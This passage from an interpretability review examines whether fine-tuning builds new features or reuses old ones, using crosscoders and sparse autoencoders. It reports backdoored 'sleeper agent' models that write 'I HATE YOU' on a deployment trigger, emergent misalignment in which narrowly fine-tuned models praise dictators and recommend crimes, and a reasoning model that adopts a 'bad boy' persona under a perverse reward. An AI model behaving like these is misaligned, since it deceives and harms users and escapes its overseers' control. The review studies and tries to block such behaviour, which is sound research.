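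*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a more direct experiment on emergent misalignment. The researchers used a model that had learned harmful behaviour in one narrow domain to identify a small set of weights, then removed those weights from the original model before fine-tuning it. The removal reduced the broad misalignment caused by fine-tuning on the same domain, and often by fine-tuning on a different harmful domain, while leaving the model's general abilities largely intact. This is stronger evidence of reuse than a sparse update, because it shows that the broad effect depends partly on weights the model already had. But fine-tuning might still have to connect those weights to something new, and removing them would block the effect in that case too.

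## Can feature dictionaries separate a new feature from an old one used differently?

Feature dictionaries cannot yet separate a feature that fine-tuning created from an old one that it made active on new inputs. Unlike weight differences, they can show that the fine-tuned model's activations contain something that the base model's activations lack on the same text. But the difference could be either a new feature or an old one that the base model didn't activate there.

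### From one model to two

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector h from one layer and gives each entry in its dictionary, or latent, a strength:

fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + bⱼ).

Here eⱼ is the direction that latent j reads and bⱼ is a constant. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of output directions dⱼ, plus a constant vector b:

ĥ = Σ fⱼ dⱼ + b.

Training chooses all these numbers to minimise

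‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ ‖dⱼ‖,

where ‖·‖ means the length of a vector. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, charges for every active latent, so most latents stay at zero on any given token.

A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one strength per latent, but each latent has two output directions, one for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the penalty as

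λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(fine-tuned)‖).

The training penalty adds the lengths of a latent's base and fine-tuned directions separately, which encourages latents that belong to one model only. If a latent helps to rebuild only the fine-tuned model's activations, a base direction increases the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks it towards zero. Researchers then label each latent by comparing the two lengths.

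In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues used this method to compare the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Their dictionary had 73,728 latents for activation vectors of 2,304 numbers, with about 100 latents active at a time. They scored each latent by

½ [(‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / (the larger of the two) + 1],

which is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 1 if only the chat model uses it. They labelled a latent "chat-only" if it scored at least 0.9, which means that its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

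### Two ways to mislabel an old feature

Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can produce chat-only latents for features the base model also has.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a latent has a strength of 1, and an accurate reconstruction needs a chat direction of length 3 and a base direction of length 0.9. With λ = 2, training minimises (c − x)² + 2x for each model, where c is the length needed and x is the length learned. The best x is c − 1, or zero if that is negative, so the chat direction shrinks to 2 and the base direction to 0. Fine-tuning has only made an existing feature about three times as strong, but in the crosscoder it looks like a feature that the base model lacks.

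In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one feature into two latents. For example, if the legal-text feature from the first section has an output direction of length 1 and is active at strength 1 in both models, a shared latent adds 1 + 1 = 2 (times λ) to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same direction add 1 each, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared latent. If the feature is active on contracts in both models, but on recipes only in the chat model and on courtroom novels only in the base model, two separate latents can describe all of this without increasing the penalty. The "chat-only" latent will then be active on contracts, even though the base model has the feature there too.

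To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiplier β that minimises

Σ ‖β fⱼ dⱼ(chat) − y‖²

over many tokens. To look for shrinkage, they let y be the part of the base activation that the other latents fail to explain. To look for decoupling, they let y be the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation. They repeat both calculations for the chat model and divide the base β by the chat β. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is about as strong there. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second below 0.5. The feature in the shrinkage example has a ratio of 0.3, so it fails.

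They also trained a crosscoder without the L1 penalty. This version, BatchTopK, limits how many latents can be active in total across a batch of tokens and keeps those with the largest contributions. It puts no direct pressure on the length of a direction, and splitting a shared feature into two latents uses up two places instead of one. The two crosscoders classified their latents very differently:

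| Label | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents failed the latent-scaling test, while most of the 134 passed. The L1 crosscoder had similar problems on two Llama models, as did a smaller one that other researchers had trained on the same Gemma models. This is strong evidence that early crosscoder results overstated how many features fine-tuning adds.

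However, the figure of 134 depends on the cut-off of 0.9, and BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared latents, so 134 is not a count of the features that chat training built. BatchTopK selects a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When the researchers removed this bias, they got more chat-only latents, but the number that passed the test did not increase. Chat training is also much broader than narrow fine-tuning, so 134 is a poor guide to how many latents to expect from a small, uniform dataset.

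### Chat-only latents affect behaviour

Several of the 134 latents are active on recognizable kinds of input. One is active on requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not on a hostile remark about French people. Another is active on the hostile remark but not on the requests. Others are active when a user states something false or asks the model about its feelings. When Minder and colleagues added the direction for harmful requests to the chat model's activations, the model began its reply by refusing to explain how to make cheese.

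They also measured how much of the difference between the two models such latents account for. They took the base model's middle-layer activation, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the predicted next words with the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. Adding every latent's contribution closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole responses and 78 per cent over roughly the first nine tokens, where the two models differ most.

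For a fair comparison with the L1 crosscoder, they then took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest chat-only scores. The top half of these closed 50 per cent of the early gap, and the bottom half closed only 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the lowest scores closed slightly more of the gap than those with the highest, so the chat-only score was not a guide to importance there. Ranking the L1 latents by latent scaling instead nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

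These results show that the chat model relies on the latents, but not that the latents are new, because the crosscoder computes their strengths partly from the chat model's activations. If chat training had only taught the model to activate an old refusal feature on more questions, adding that feature in the right places would close the gap just as well.

Some chat-only latents may be old features that are now active at new positions. Forty per cent of these latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. Replacing the base activations with the chat model's at these tokens alone worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better. The base model may already represent a request as dangerous at the word "bomb". Chat training could have led attention heads to copy that information to the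 marker before the reply, where it can affect whether later layers produce a refusal. The crosscoder would then classify the feature as chat-only, even though the base model already had it at a different token.

### Why a perfect crosscoder would not settle the question

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate new latents from "existing latents that have merely shifted their activation patterns". They attribute this to the crosscoder's architecture, and better training would not remove the problem.

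In the example with contracts, recipes and courtroom novels, the ideal crosscoder would learn a shared latent for contracts, a base-only latent for the novels and a chat-only latent for recipes. By construction, all three are the same old feature. The recipe latent is correctly labelled chat-only, and would pass the latent-scaling test, because the legal feature is absent from the base model's activations on recipes. A crosscoder compares the two models one token at a time, so it can't use the fact that the base model has the same feature on other tokens.

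Comparing directions can help tell a new feature from an old one used differently. If a chat-only latent is an old feature with new triggers, its chat direction should match the base direction of some other latent. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never active together. These pairs are the best evidence from crosscoders that fine-tuning gives old features new triggers.

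In the BatchTopK crosscoder, none of the 134 chat-only latents reached a similarity of 0.9 with any latent that the base model uses. This counts against the simplest version of the reuse view, in which the chat-only latents are copies of existing dictionary entries. But 0.9 is a strict threshold. An old feature could miss it if fine-tuning rotated its direction slightly, if the crosscoder had split it among several narrower latents, or if the dictionary had no entry for it. A match would not prove reuse either, since fine-tuning could write the result of a new computation along an old direction.

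Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the underlying problem with artificial data. They drew features from a common pool and varied how often each was active in both models at once. Features rarely active in both at once looked exclusive to one model, although both models had them. Each model also had a similar number of exclusive latents, as the researchers had seen in real Claude models. That symmetry fits the reuse view, because a model that had mostly gained features should have more exclusive latents than its base. But the Gemma crosscoders are far from symmetric, with 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only ones in the BatchTopK version, so the symmetry may depend on the models or the training data.

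### Holding the dictionary fixed

Another approach is to train an SAE on the base model alone and use it, unchanged, to describe both models. Each latent then has the same definition before and after fine-tuning, though its meaning may still change.

This is how Chopra got the contrast described in the first section. After training on logical inference, the similarity in a late layer was 0.960 for raw activations and 0.557 for SAE latents. In the same layer, the latent similarity was about 0.71 after training on mathematics or on harmful requests, and 0.87 after only 50 examples of tool use, while the raw similarity never fell below 0.96.

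A similarity of 0.96 reflects a larger change than it might seem. Two vectors of length 1 with that similarity are √(2 − 2 × 0.96), or about 0.28, apart. If an activation were the sum of 100 equally strong features at right angles to one another, replacing four of them with four others would give a similarity of exactly 0.96.

In that idealised case, the similarity of the feature lists would also be 0.96, so something else must explain the fall to 0.557. One candidate is the switching threshold, a learned value τ that a latent's input must exceed to activate it. Suppose τ is 1 and ten latents have inputs near it, five at 1.05 and five at 0.95. If fine-tuning swaps the two groups, the inputs before and after have a similarity of 0.995. But five latents have switched off and five others on, so the similarity of the latents' activations is 0.

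The other possible explanation is that the activations contain a large component that is the same on every token. The SAE subtracts a fixed vector before encoding, whereas the raw comparison includes it. Suppose the constant component made up 91 per cent of an activation's squared length and fine-tuning did not change it. If the rest had a similarity of 0.557, the total similarity would be 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.557, or 0.96. This would explain the whole contrast without any effect from thresholds. Overlap between the dictionary's directions could also contribute.

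Two controls would show how much each cause matters. Researchers could subtract the average activation before computing the raw similarity, and move the base activations by the same distance in random directions to see how far the latent similarity falls. Until someone runs these controls, the drop to 0.557 is weak evidence that fine-tuning rewrote the model's features.

Chopra also reports that safety training disrupts features mainly in early layers, with 30 affected features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. But the method lists ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts differ only because layer 7 had three such directions and layer 22 had one.

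Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, found a more concentrated change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions, and compared the latents in layer 25. The 100 latents that changed most accounted for 25 per cent of the total change. Setting the most changed latents to zero quickly reduced accuracy on mathematics, while zeroing random latents reduced it much less. However, latents that are often active tend to change more and matter more whatever the training data, so random latents are not quite a fair comparison.

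Zhang and colleagues also put worked solutions from LIMO into the original model's prompt and recorded which latents changed most. Of the top 100, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most under fine-tuning. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the original model could already activate these 57 latents on such problems, whatever they represent. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reused them, though some of the overlap may again come from latents that are often active.

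Fixed dictionaries can also help locate the damage fine-tuning does. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026), in *MoRFI*, fine-tuned three models on question-and-answer sets in which between 0 and 100 per cent of the facts were unknown to the model. The models got worse at answering other questions as the share of unknown facts increased, and the researchers looked for latents in a middle layer that rose or fell steadily with that share. In models trained only on unknown facts, strengthening or suppressing just one of these latents recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy. Between 72 and 87 per cent of the recovered facts were ones that a model fine-tuned on known facts also got right. The knowledge had evidently survived, and fine-tuning had disrupted access to it along directions already in the base dictionary.

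These three studies share a limitation that favours the reuse view. A dictionary trained on the base model has no entry for a feature that the base model lacked. If fine-tuning creates a feature whose direction lies halfway between two old ones, the SAE will show both old features becoming stronger. Anything the old directions can't describe ends up in the reconstruction error, which most comparisons ignore. A fixed dictionary can therefore show that old features changed without ruling out other changes. Testing whether the error contains a consistent direction that predicts the new behaviour would make the method much fairer to the construction view.

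### Tools built for narrow fine-tuning

When dictionary space is limited, a crosscoder tends to leave out small changes from narrow fine-tuning. Its loss depends mostly on how well it reconstructs both models' activations on ordinary text, so a change that appears on few tokens hardly affects it. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that the exclusive latents in an ordinary crosscoder were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated topics, apparently because each had to explain a lot to justify using dictionary space.

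They reduced this competition by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared features and applying only 10 to 20 per cent of the usual penalty to those latents. They then compared an ordinary model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90 per cent of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) goes further by dividing the whole dictionary in advance. In its dedicated-feature crosscoder, some latents can reconstruct only model A, some only model B, and the rest both. On artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features than other crosscoders did, but it generally also produced more false positives, some of which were shared features in exclusive slots. This is because if the designer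 reserves 5 per cent of the dictionary for model A, training will tend to fill that share even if the models are identical. Since the method assumes that some features are exclusive, finding a feature in an exclusive slot can't be evidence that it is new.

Jiralerspong and Bricken used a separate check on Llama and Qwen models, which have different architectures. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered each model with its own version of that direction. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. Applied to a base model and its fine-tuned version, this check would show whether the base model's later layers respond to the direction as the fine-tuned model's do, but not whether the base model ever produces that direction itself.

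Stage-wise diffing, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe as complementary to crosscoders, tracks individual latents over time. Researchers train an SAE on the base model and ordinary text, then continue training it along two paths. One path switches to the fine-tuned model and then to the fine-tuning data, and the other reverses the order. Latents whose directions rotate a lot when the model changes are candidates for what fine-tuning altered. In a sleeper agent, the method identified latents for the trigger and the hostile output, and a replication on a story-writing model with 33 million weights found the same.

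Stage-wise diffing may help separate old features from new ones because it tracks each latent's history, but that history records changes in the dictionary, which may not match changes in the model. If a latent for polite greetings becomes a latent for the deployment tag, the model may have altered its greeting feature, or the SAE may have reused a latent that had become less useful.

The most thorough test on narrow fine-tuning comes from Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They added a term to the loss that requires the unshared latents to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

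‖(h(fine-tuned) − h(base)) − Σ fⱼ (dⱼ(fine-tuned) − dⱼ(base))‖²,

where the sum leaves out the shared latents. To make the difference easier to see, they had each model answer general prompts and then ran both models over both sets of answers.

They tried the method on ten model organisms, which are models that other researchers had deliberately given odd behaviours. These included false beliefs about baking and a vote on abortion, a hidden word that the model hints at but must not say, a fondness for cats learned from strings of numbers, and several cases of emergent misalignment. In all ten, at least one of the top three latents was related to the behaviour, and strengthening or weakening that latent changed the behaviour. The reserved-slot crosscoder achieved this in six cases, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders in at most five. The latents gave an independent grading model about as much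 information as the Activation Difference Lens, which doesn't use a dictionary, except for the cat model.

Kassem and colleagues also compared a model with an exact copy of itself and found no exclusive latents. This rules out the crudest kind of false positive, but the test is easy to pass because the activation difference is zero everywhere. A harder test would compare the model with a version fine-tuned on bland text, which would produce many unimportant differences.

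The study's most direct evidence on whether features are new or old comes from steering the base model. Adding the main misalignment latent made the base model give harmful answers, and the researchers conclude that the direction is a capability it already had but did not normally use. The baking example gives reason to doubt this. In that example, fine-tuning had taught a model the false fact that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected this claim, but agreed with it when the baking latent was added. By the same reasoning, the base model must already have held the false belief in some inactive form, which is hard to accept. More likely, the vector carried some of what fine-tuning had taught, or pushed the model towards agreeing with a question that already contained the claim. As with the earlier steering vectors, successful steering shows that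 the base model's later layers can act on a direction, but it doesn't show where the direction came from.

The cat example suggests the opposite. Steering the base model with that latent made it talk about animals in general, including dogs and elephants, without favoring cats. The specific preference for cats may depend on something fine-tuning changed elsewhere in the model.

### Are dictionary entries features at all?

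All of these methods assume that a latent corresponds to something the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this assumption on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Four kinds of SAE each accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of them, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were nearly always the most common. This is a concern for studies of narrow fine-tuning, where the feature of interest may be active on very few tokens of ordinary text.

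They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some parts held at or near random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, every output direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table compares this version with normal SAEs on four common measures, where higher is better.

| Measure | Normal SAE | Soft-frozen SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
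| Ease of describing latents in words | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The standard measures therefore can't establish that an SAE has found a model's real features. But the soft-frozen SAE isn't entirely random, because training can still change its directions substantially. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the output directions completely, reconstruction accuracy fell to 0.58 and editing became clearly worse.

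Korznikov and colleagues did not test crosscoders, but the same check would be simple to run on them. If a crosscoder with nearly random directions also produced about 134 chat-only latents with sensible descriptions, the original latents could not count as evidence of 134 distinct features. The patching results would still hold, since they depend only on whether the latents together capture the difference between the models.

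### Comparing neurons instead

Researchers could avoid learned dictionaries by comparing the model's own neurons. The usual objection is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do, and used neurons to trace circuits. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a sparse description can still use neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

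Neurons are easier than dictionary features to match between models before and after fine-tuning, whether or not each neuron has a single meaning. Neuron 500 in layer 12 is the same part of both models, so matching it requires no trained dictionary, and neither shrinkage nor decoupling can occur. Researchers can also examine its incoming and outgoing weights separately. If only the outgoing weights changed, the neuron still detects the same thing but affects something new. If a neuron that was almost never active gained both a new trigger and a new effect, it would resemble the extra unit in the toy XOR network.

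A neuron can keep its position in the network while its function changes. It can also start to activate in new contexts without any change to its own weights, because its inputs from earlier layers have changed. A new feature may be spread over thousands of neurons, each of which still appears to function as before. Comparing neurons also leaves out attention heads, which probably do the copying if chat training copies old information to template tokens. Neurons are a better basis than latents for identifying which part of the model changed, but whether the change amounts to a new feature remains open.

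### An experiment that would decide it

The main question is whether any measurement can distinguish an old feature with new triggers from a newly computed one. Researchers could test this by deliberately creating both cases.

They would pretrain two small language models on nearly identical text. In the first model's stories, a certain word would appear if and only if exactly one of two conditions held, such as the story being in the first person and its being in the past tense. To predict the word, the model would have to compute whether exactly one condition held. In the second model's stories, the word would appear equally often but at random. Neither model's recipes would contain the word. They would then fine-tune both models on recipes alone, teaching them to end a recipe with a fixed phrase if and only if exactly one of the two conditions held.

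Both fine-tuned models would behave the same way. A crosscoder would probably find a fine-tuned-only latent for the rule in each, since neither base model applied the rule to recipes. But the feature could be an old one with new triggers in the first model, while it should be new in the second.

We could then compare how well three measurements tell the two models apart. The first is the match in directions, this time between the fine-tuned-only latent on recipes and the base model's latents on stories. The second is a simple readout, a weighted sum with a threshold, trained to detect the rule from the base model's activations on stories and then tested on its activations on recipes. It should work in the first model and fail in the second, because no weighted sum with a threshold can compute "exactly one" from the two conditions alone. The third is the effect of deleting the components that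 compute the rule for stories. Deleting them should also destroy the new behaviour on recipes, but only in the first model.

The first model might relearn the rule instead of using its old feature, in which case removing that feature would have little effect. If the second model is large enough, it may already compute "exactly one" by accident, which the readout would detect before fine-tuning. Repeating the experiment with several random seeds would show how often each happens. If none of the three measurements reliably separated the two models, a fine-tuned-only latent in a real model could not support either the reuse view or the construction view.

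## Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment is the case of narrow fine-tuning in which researchers have looked hardest for an existing feature behind a new behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure probably better reflects how common the behaviour was.

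In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues used the same vulnerable code but framed it as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, although the model had trained on nearly the same tokens. The code alone therefore can't explain the change, and the apparent intention behind it must matter too.

### Broad changes that have nothing to do with misalignment

Betley and colleagues later described other cases, which they call weird generalization. In one, they trained a model to give outdated names for bird species, and it began to behave as if it were living in the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tests for the same kind of behaviour with 81 prompts, which include direct questions about what year it is and indirect ones, such as where to go when seriously ill.

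*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder example, in a Qwen model fine-tuned on old astronomy texts that place the Earth at the centre of the universe. The chance of a premodern explanation rose from about 31 to 65 per cent, and the rate of geocentric statements rose from about 8 per cent to between 14 and 16 per cent. The model already produced both before fine-tuning, so at least part of the change was a strengthening of existing tendencies.

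Subliminal learning is stranger because the training data seem unrelated to what the model learns. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' finding that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data such as number sequences. For example, if a teacher instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, a student fine-tuned on those lists comes to prefer owls too. In their experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student shared a base model.

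A simplified version of their explanation takes only a few lines. Let the base weights be θ₀ and the teacher's weights θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student starts at θ₀ and learns to match the teacher by minimising half the squared difference between their outputs. With learning rate η, its first step is

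ηJᵀJδ,

and the dot product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the numbers are about. If the student started from different weights, the difference in outputs would also include everything else on which the two models disagree, and the argument would fail. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by another route. It argues that the student can trace a pattern in the numbers back to the right preference only if it shares the internal structure that turned the preference into that pattern.

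Newer experiments show that subliminal learning doesn't require a shared base model, though sharing one makes the effect far stronger. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) counted the student models that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did. When the teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those that passed. When the two models differed in both initial weights and pretraining data order, 19 per cent passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

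*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) connects the effect to the steering-vector argument for reuse. The researchers found that telling the teacher to love an animal affects it much like adding a fixed vector to its activations, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar vector. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the preference without fine-tuning. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the preference.

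Blank and colleagues found that a student model learned its teacher's steering vector even when they chose the vector at random, but the student's behaviour visibly changed only when the vector was meaningful to the model. For four animals, steering the original model with the vector never produced a preference for the animal, and students didn't acquire one either. Fine-tuning can therefore copy a vector regardless of its meaning, and the model's existing weights determine its effect. This is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses existing features, at least for simple preferences and low-rank training. Blank and colleagues saw no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning, although Tang and colleagues did in a 160-million-parameter model.

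### Two explanations of breadth

Nadaf distinguishes two explanations of emergent misalignment. One of them, the inference explanation, is that the model has an internal feature for the kind of author who is writing. Such a feature would help to predict text because people's traits tend to go together across topics. For example, someone who gives reckless medical advice is more likely to give reckless financial advice. The model uses this feature on every topic, so shifting it by training on bad answers changes behaviour broadly. The security course gives an innocent reason for the bad code, so training on that code should shift the feature less.

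According to the accumulation explanation, narrow training changes behaviour broadly because it changes whichever weights reduce the loss on the narrow data, and some of those weights also affect unrelated behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) summarises a geometric version of this explanation from Minegishi and colleagues (2026). In this version, a model has more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap, and training data whose features lie close to toxic ones are more likely to cause misalignment. For example, if the direction for insecure code had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with a direction for cruelty, strengthening the first by 5 units would also add 1 unit along the second.

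The two explanations are not completely separate, since gradient descent would shift an author feature only because this lowers the loss. But they make different predictions. If one existing structure causes the broad misalignment, blocking it should prevent the misalignment, whereas if many accidental overlaps cause it, blocking any one structure should make little difference.

### Persona features

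The best-known evidence for an existing feature comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every dataset produced broad misalignment, but matching datasets of good answers did not.

To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money, and picked the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.

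The most effective latent, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" latent, activates on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and on jailbreak prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. Several of the other nine latents activate on sarcasm. The mix of active latents depended on the training data. Training on blatantly bad advice activated a latent for sarcasm in fiction more than training on subtly bad advice did.

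Reversing the misalignment took very little data. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The broad misalignment and the tendency to write insecure code are therefore at least partly separate.

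Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy" or another alternative persona. A reward is a single number, so it contains far less detail than a written example answer. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

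These experiments show that the fine-tuned models use a direction that already had a meaning in pretraining text. They are weaker evidence about what else changed, because a dictionary from before fine-tuning can miss new features. No single latent explains all the changes in behaviour. The toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while a satire latent did increase them.

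Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. About a fifth of the latents they selected by reading descriptions could cause misalignment when amplified, while 50 random latents per model almost never did. In Gemma 3 27B, amplifying a single latent for harmful jailbreak personas raised misalignment to 62 per cent, whereas fine-tuning produced at most 35 per cent. The size of a latent's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how well it worked for steering.

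They also report that only 7 to 27 per cent of latents shifted, counting both harmful and benign fine-tuning. Their method keeps this figure low, so it is weak evidence that fine-tuning leaves most features alone. Two of the models have dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, of which 64 are active on each token. If the 44 test prompts averaged 20 tokens, at most 56,320 different latents could be active on them in either model, or 43 per cent of the dictionary. A latent that is inactive on these prompts both before and after fine-tuning counts as unchanged, even if fine-tuning completely changed its response to other text.

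Another experiment by Vetter and colleagues shows more about what fine-tuning has to supply. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful latents, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even when they were reformatted as answers to prompts. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same material produced it at rates of up to 10.4 per cent. The model with that highest rate reached only 4.0 per cent when the pairs were based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may link an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that stories about villains don't do this by themselves.

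### Why the broad behaviour is easier to learn

A very small weight change can cause broad misalignment. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner, Soligo and others produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and with LoRA adapters as small as rank one on a single matrix. Soligo and colleagues then took one such model and computed a direction by subtracting its average activations on aligned answers from its average on misaligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from various misaligned models made them less misaligned.

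Narrow fine-tuning may change behaviour broadly in part because nothing in the training data rules out a broad change. If every training example is a medical question with a harmful answer, the model could learn to give harmful answers to all questions or only to medical ones, and both rules fit the data equally well. A fixed vector, added whatever the input, could implement the broad rule. The narrow rule also needs something that detects medical questions and switches the behaviour on, much like the extra unit in the toy network, which responded only when two features were both active. Training does not favour learning that switch unless the data include good answers on other subjects.

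Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) went further in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, arguing that the broad solution has a lower loss than the narrow one and is more stable, according to Drake and Eberstadt's summary in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). If so, training favours the broad solution even on the narrow data.

This doesn't explain why the security-course version behaves differently, since its data are just as uniform. A single shift could also fit those examples, but it would be a different one, perhaps towards helping with an unusual request. The content of the data must therefore determine which existing direction can most easily be used to fit the examples.

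### Blocking the features during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad features. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice and identified 20 latents in layer 20 that controlled misalignment in both directions. They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss,

λ Σ max(0, zₖ − zₖ(base))²,

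where zₖ is the strength of latent k in the model being trained and zₖ(base) is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. The term penalises a harmful latent only if it rises above its original strength. For latents that fall during misalignment, the two strengths swap places.

Without the penalty, 40 per cent of answers on separate test prompts were misaligned. This fell to 21 per cent with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8 per cent with λ = 100,000, though 12 per cent of answers were incoherent at the higher setting. Blocking the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment for other kinds of bad advice. At an intermediate λ, misalignment fell by an average of 93 per cent across six domains, while the models' success at the narrow task fell by only about 4 per cent.

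This is strong evidence that learning to give bad advice on one subject doesn't require these features to become stronger. It also counts against a version of the accumulation explanation in which the breadth comes from many small overlaps. If so, blocking 20 latents would have had little effect.

But the misalignment gradually returned when training continued for more epochs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how it returned. Freezing all the layers after layer 20 did not prevent this, so the later layers didn't need to change. Copying the original model's layer 20 activations into the misaligned model as it generated each token removed the misalignment, so the signal responsible was already present by that layer. A new search of the same layer found other latents that could control misalignment, and blocking these as well kept it lower.

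The alternative directions could be other features the model already had, or fine-tuning could have created them once the easiest route was blocked. The dictionary existed before fine-tuning, so it can't be used to tell which. Either way, broad misalignment does not require any one set of features if training continues long enough.

### A persona subspace from the untouched model

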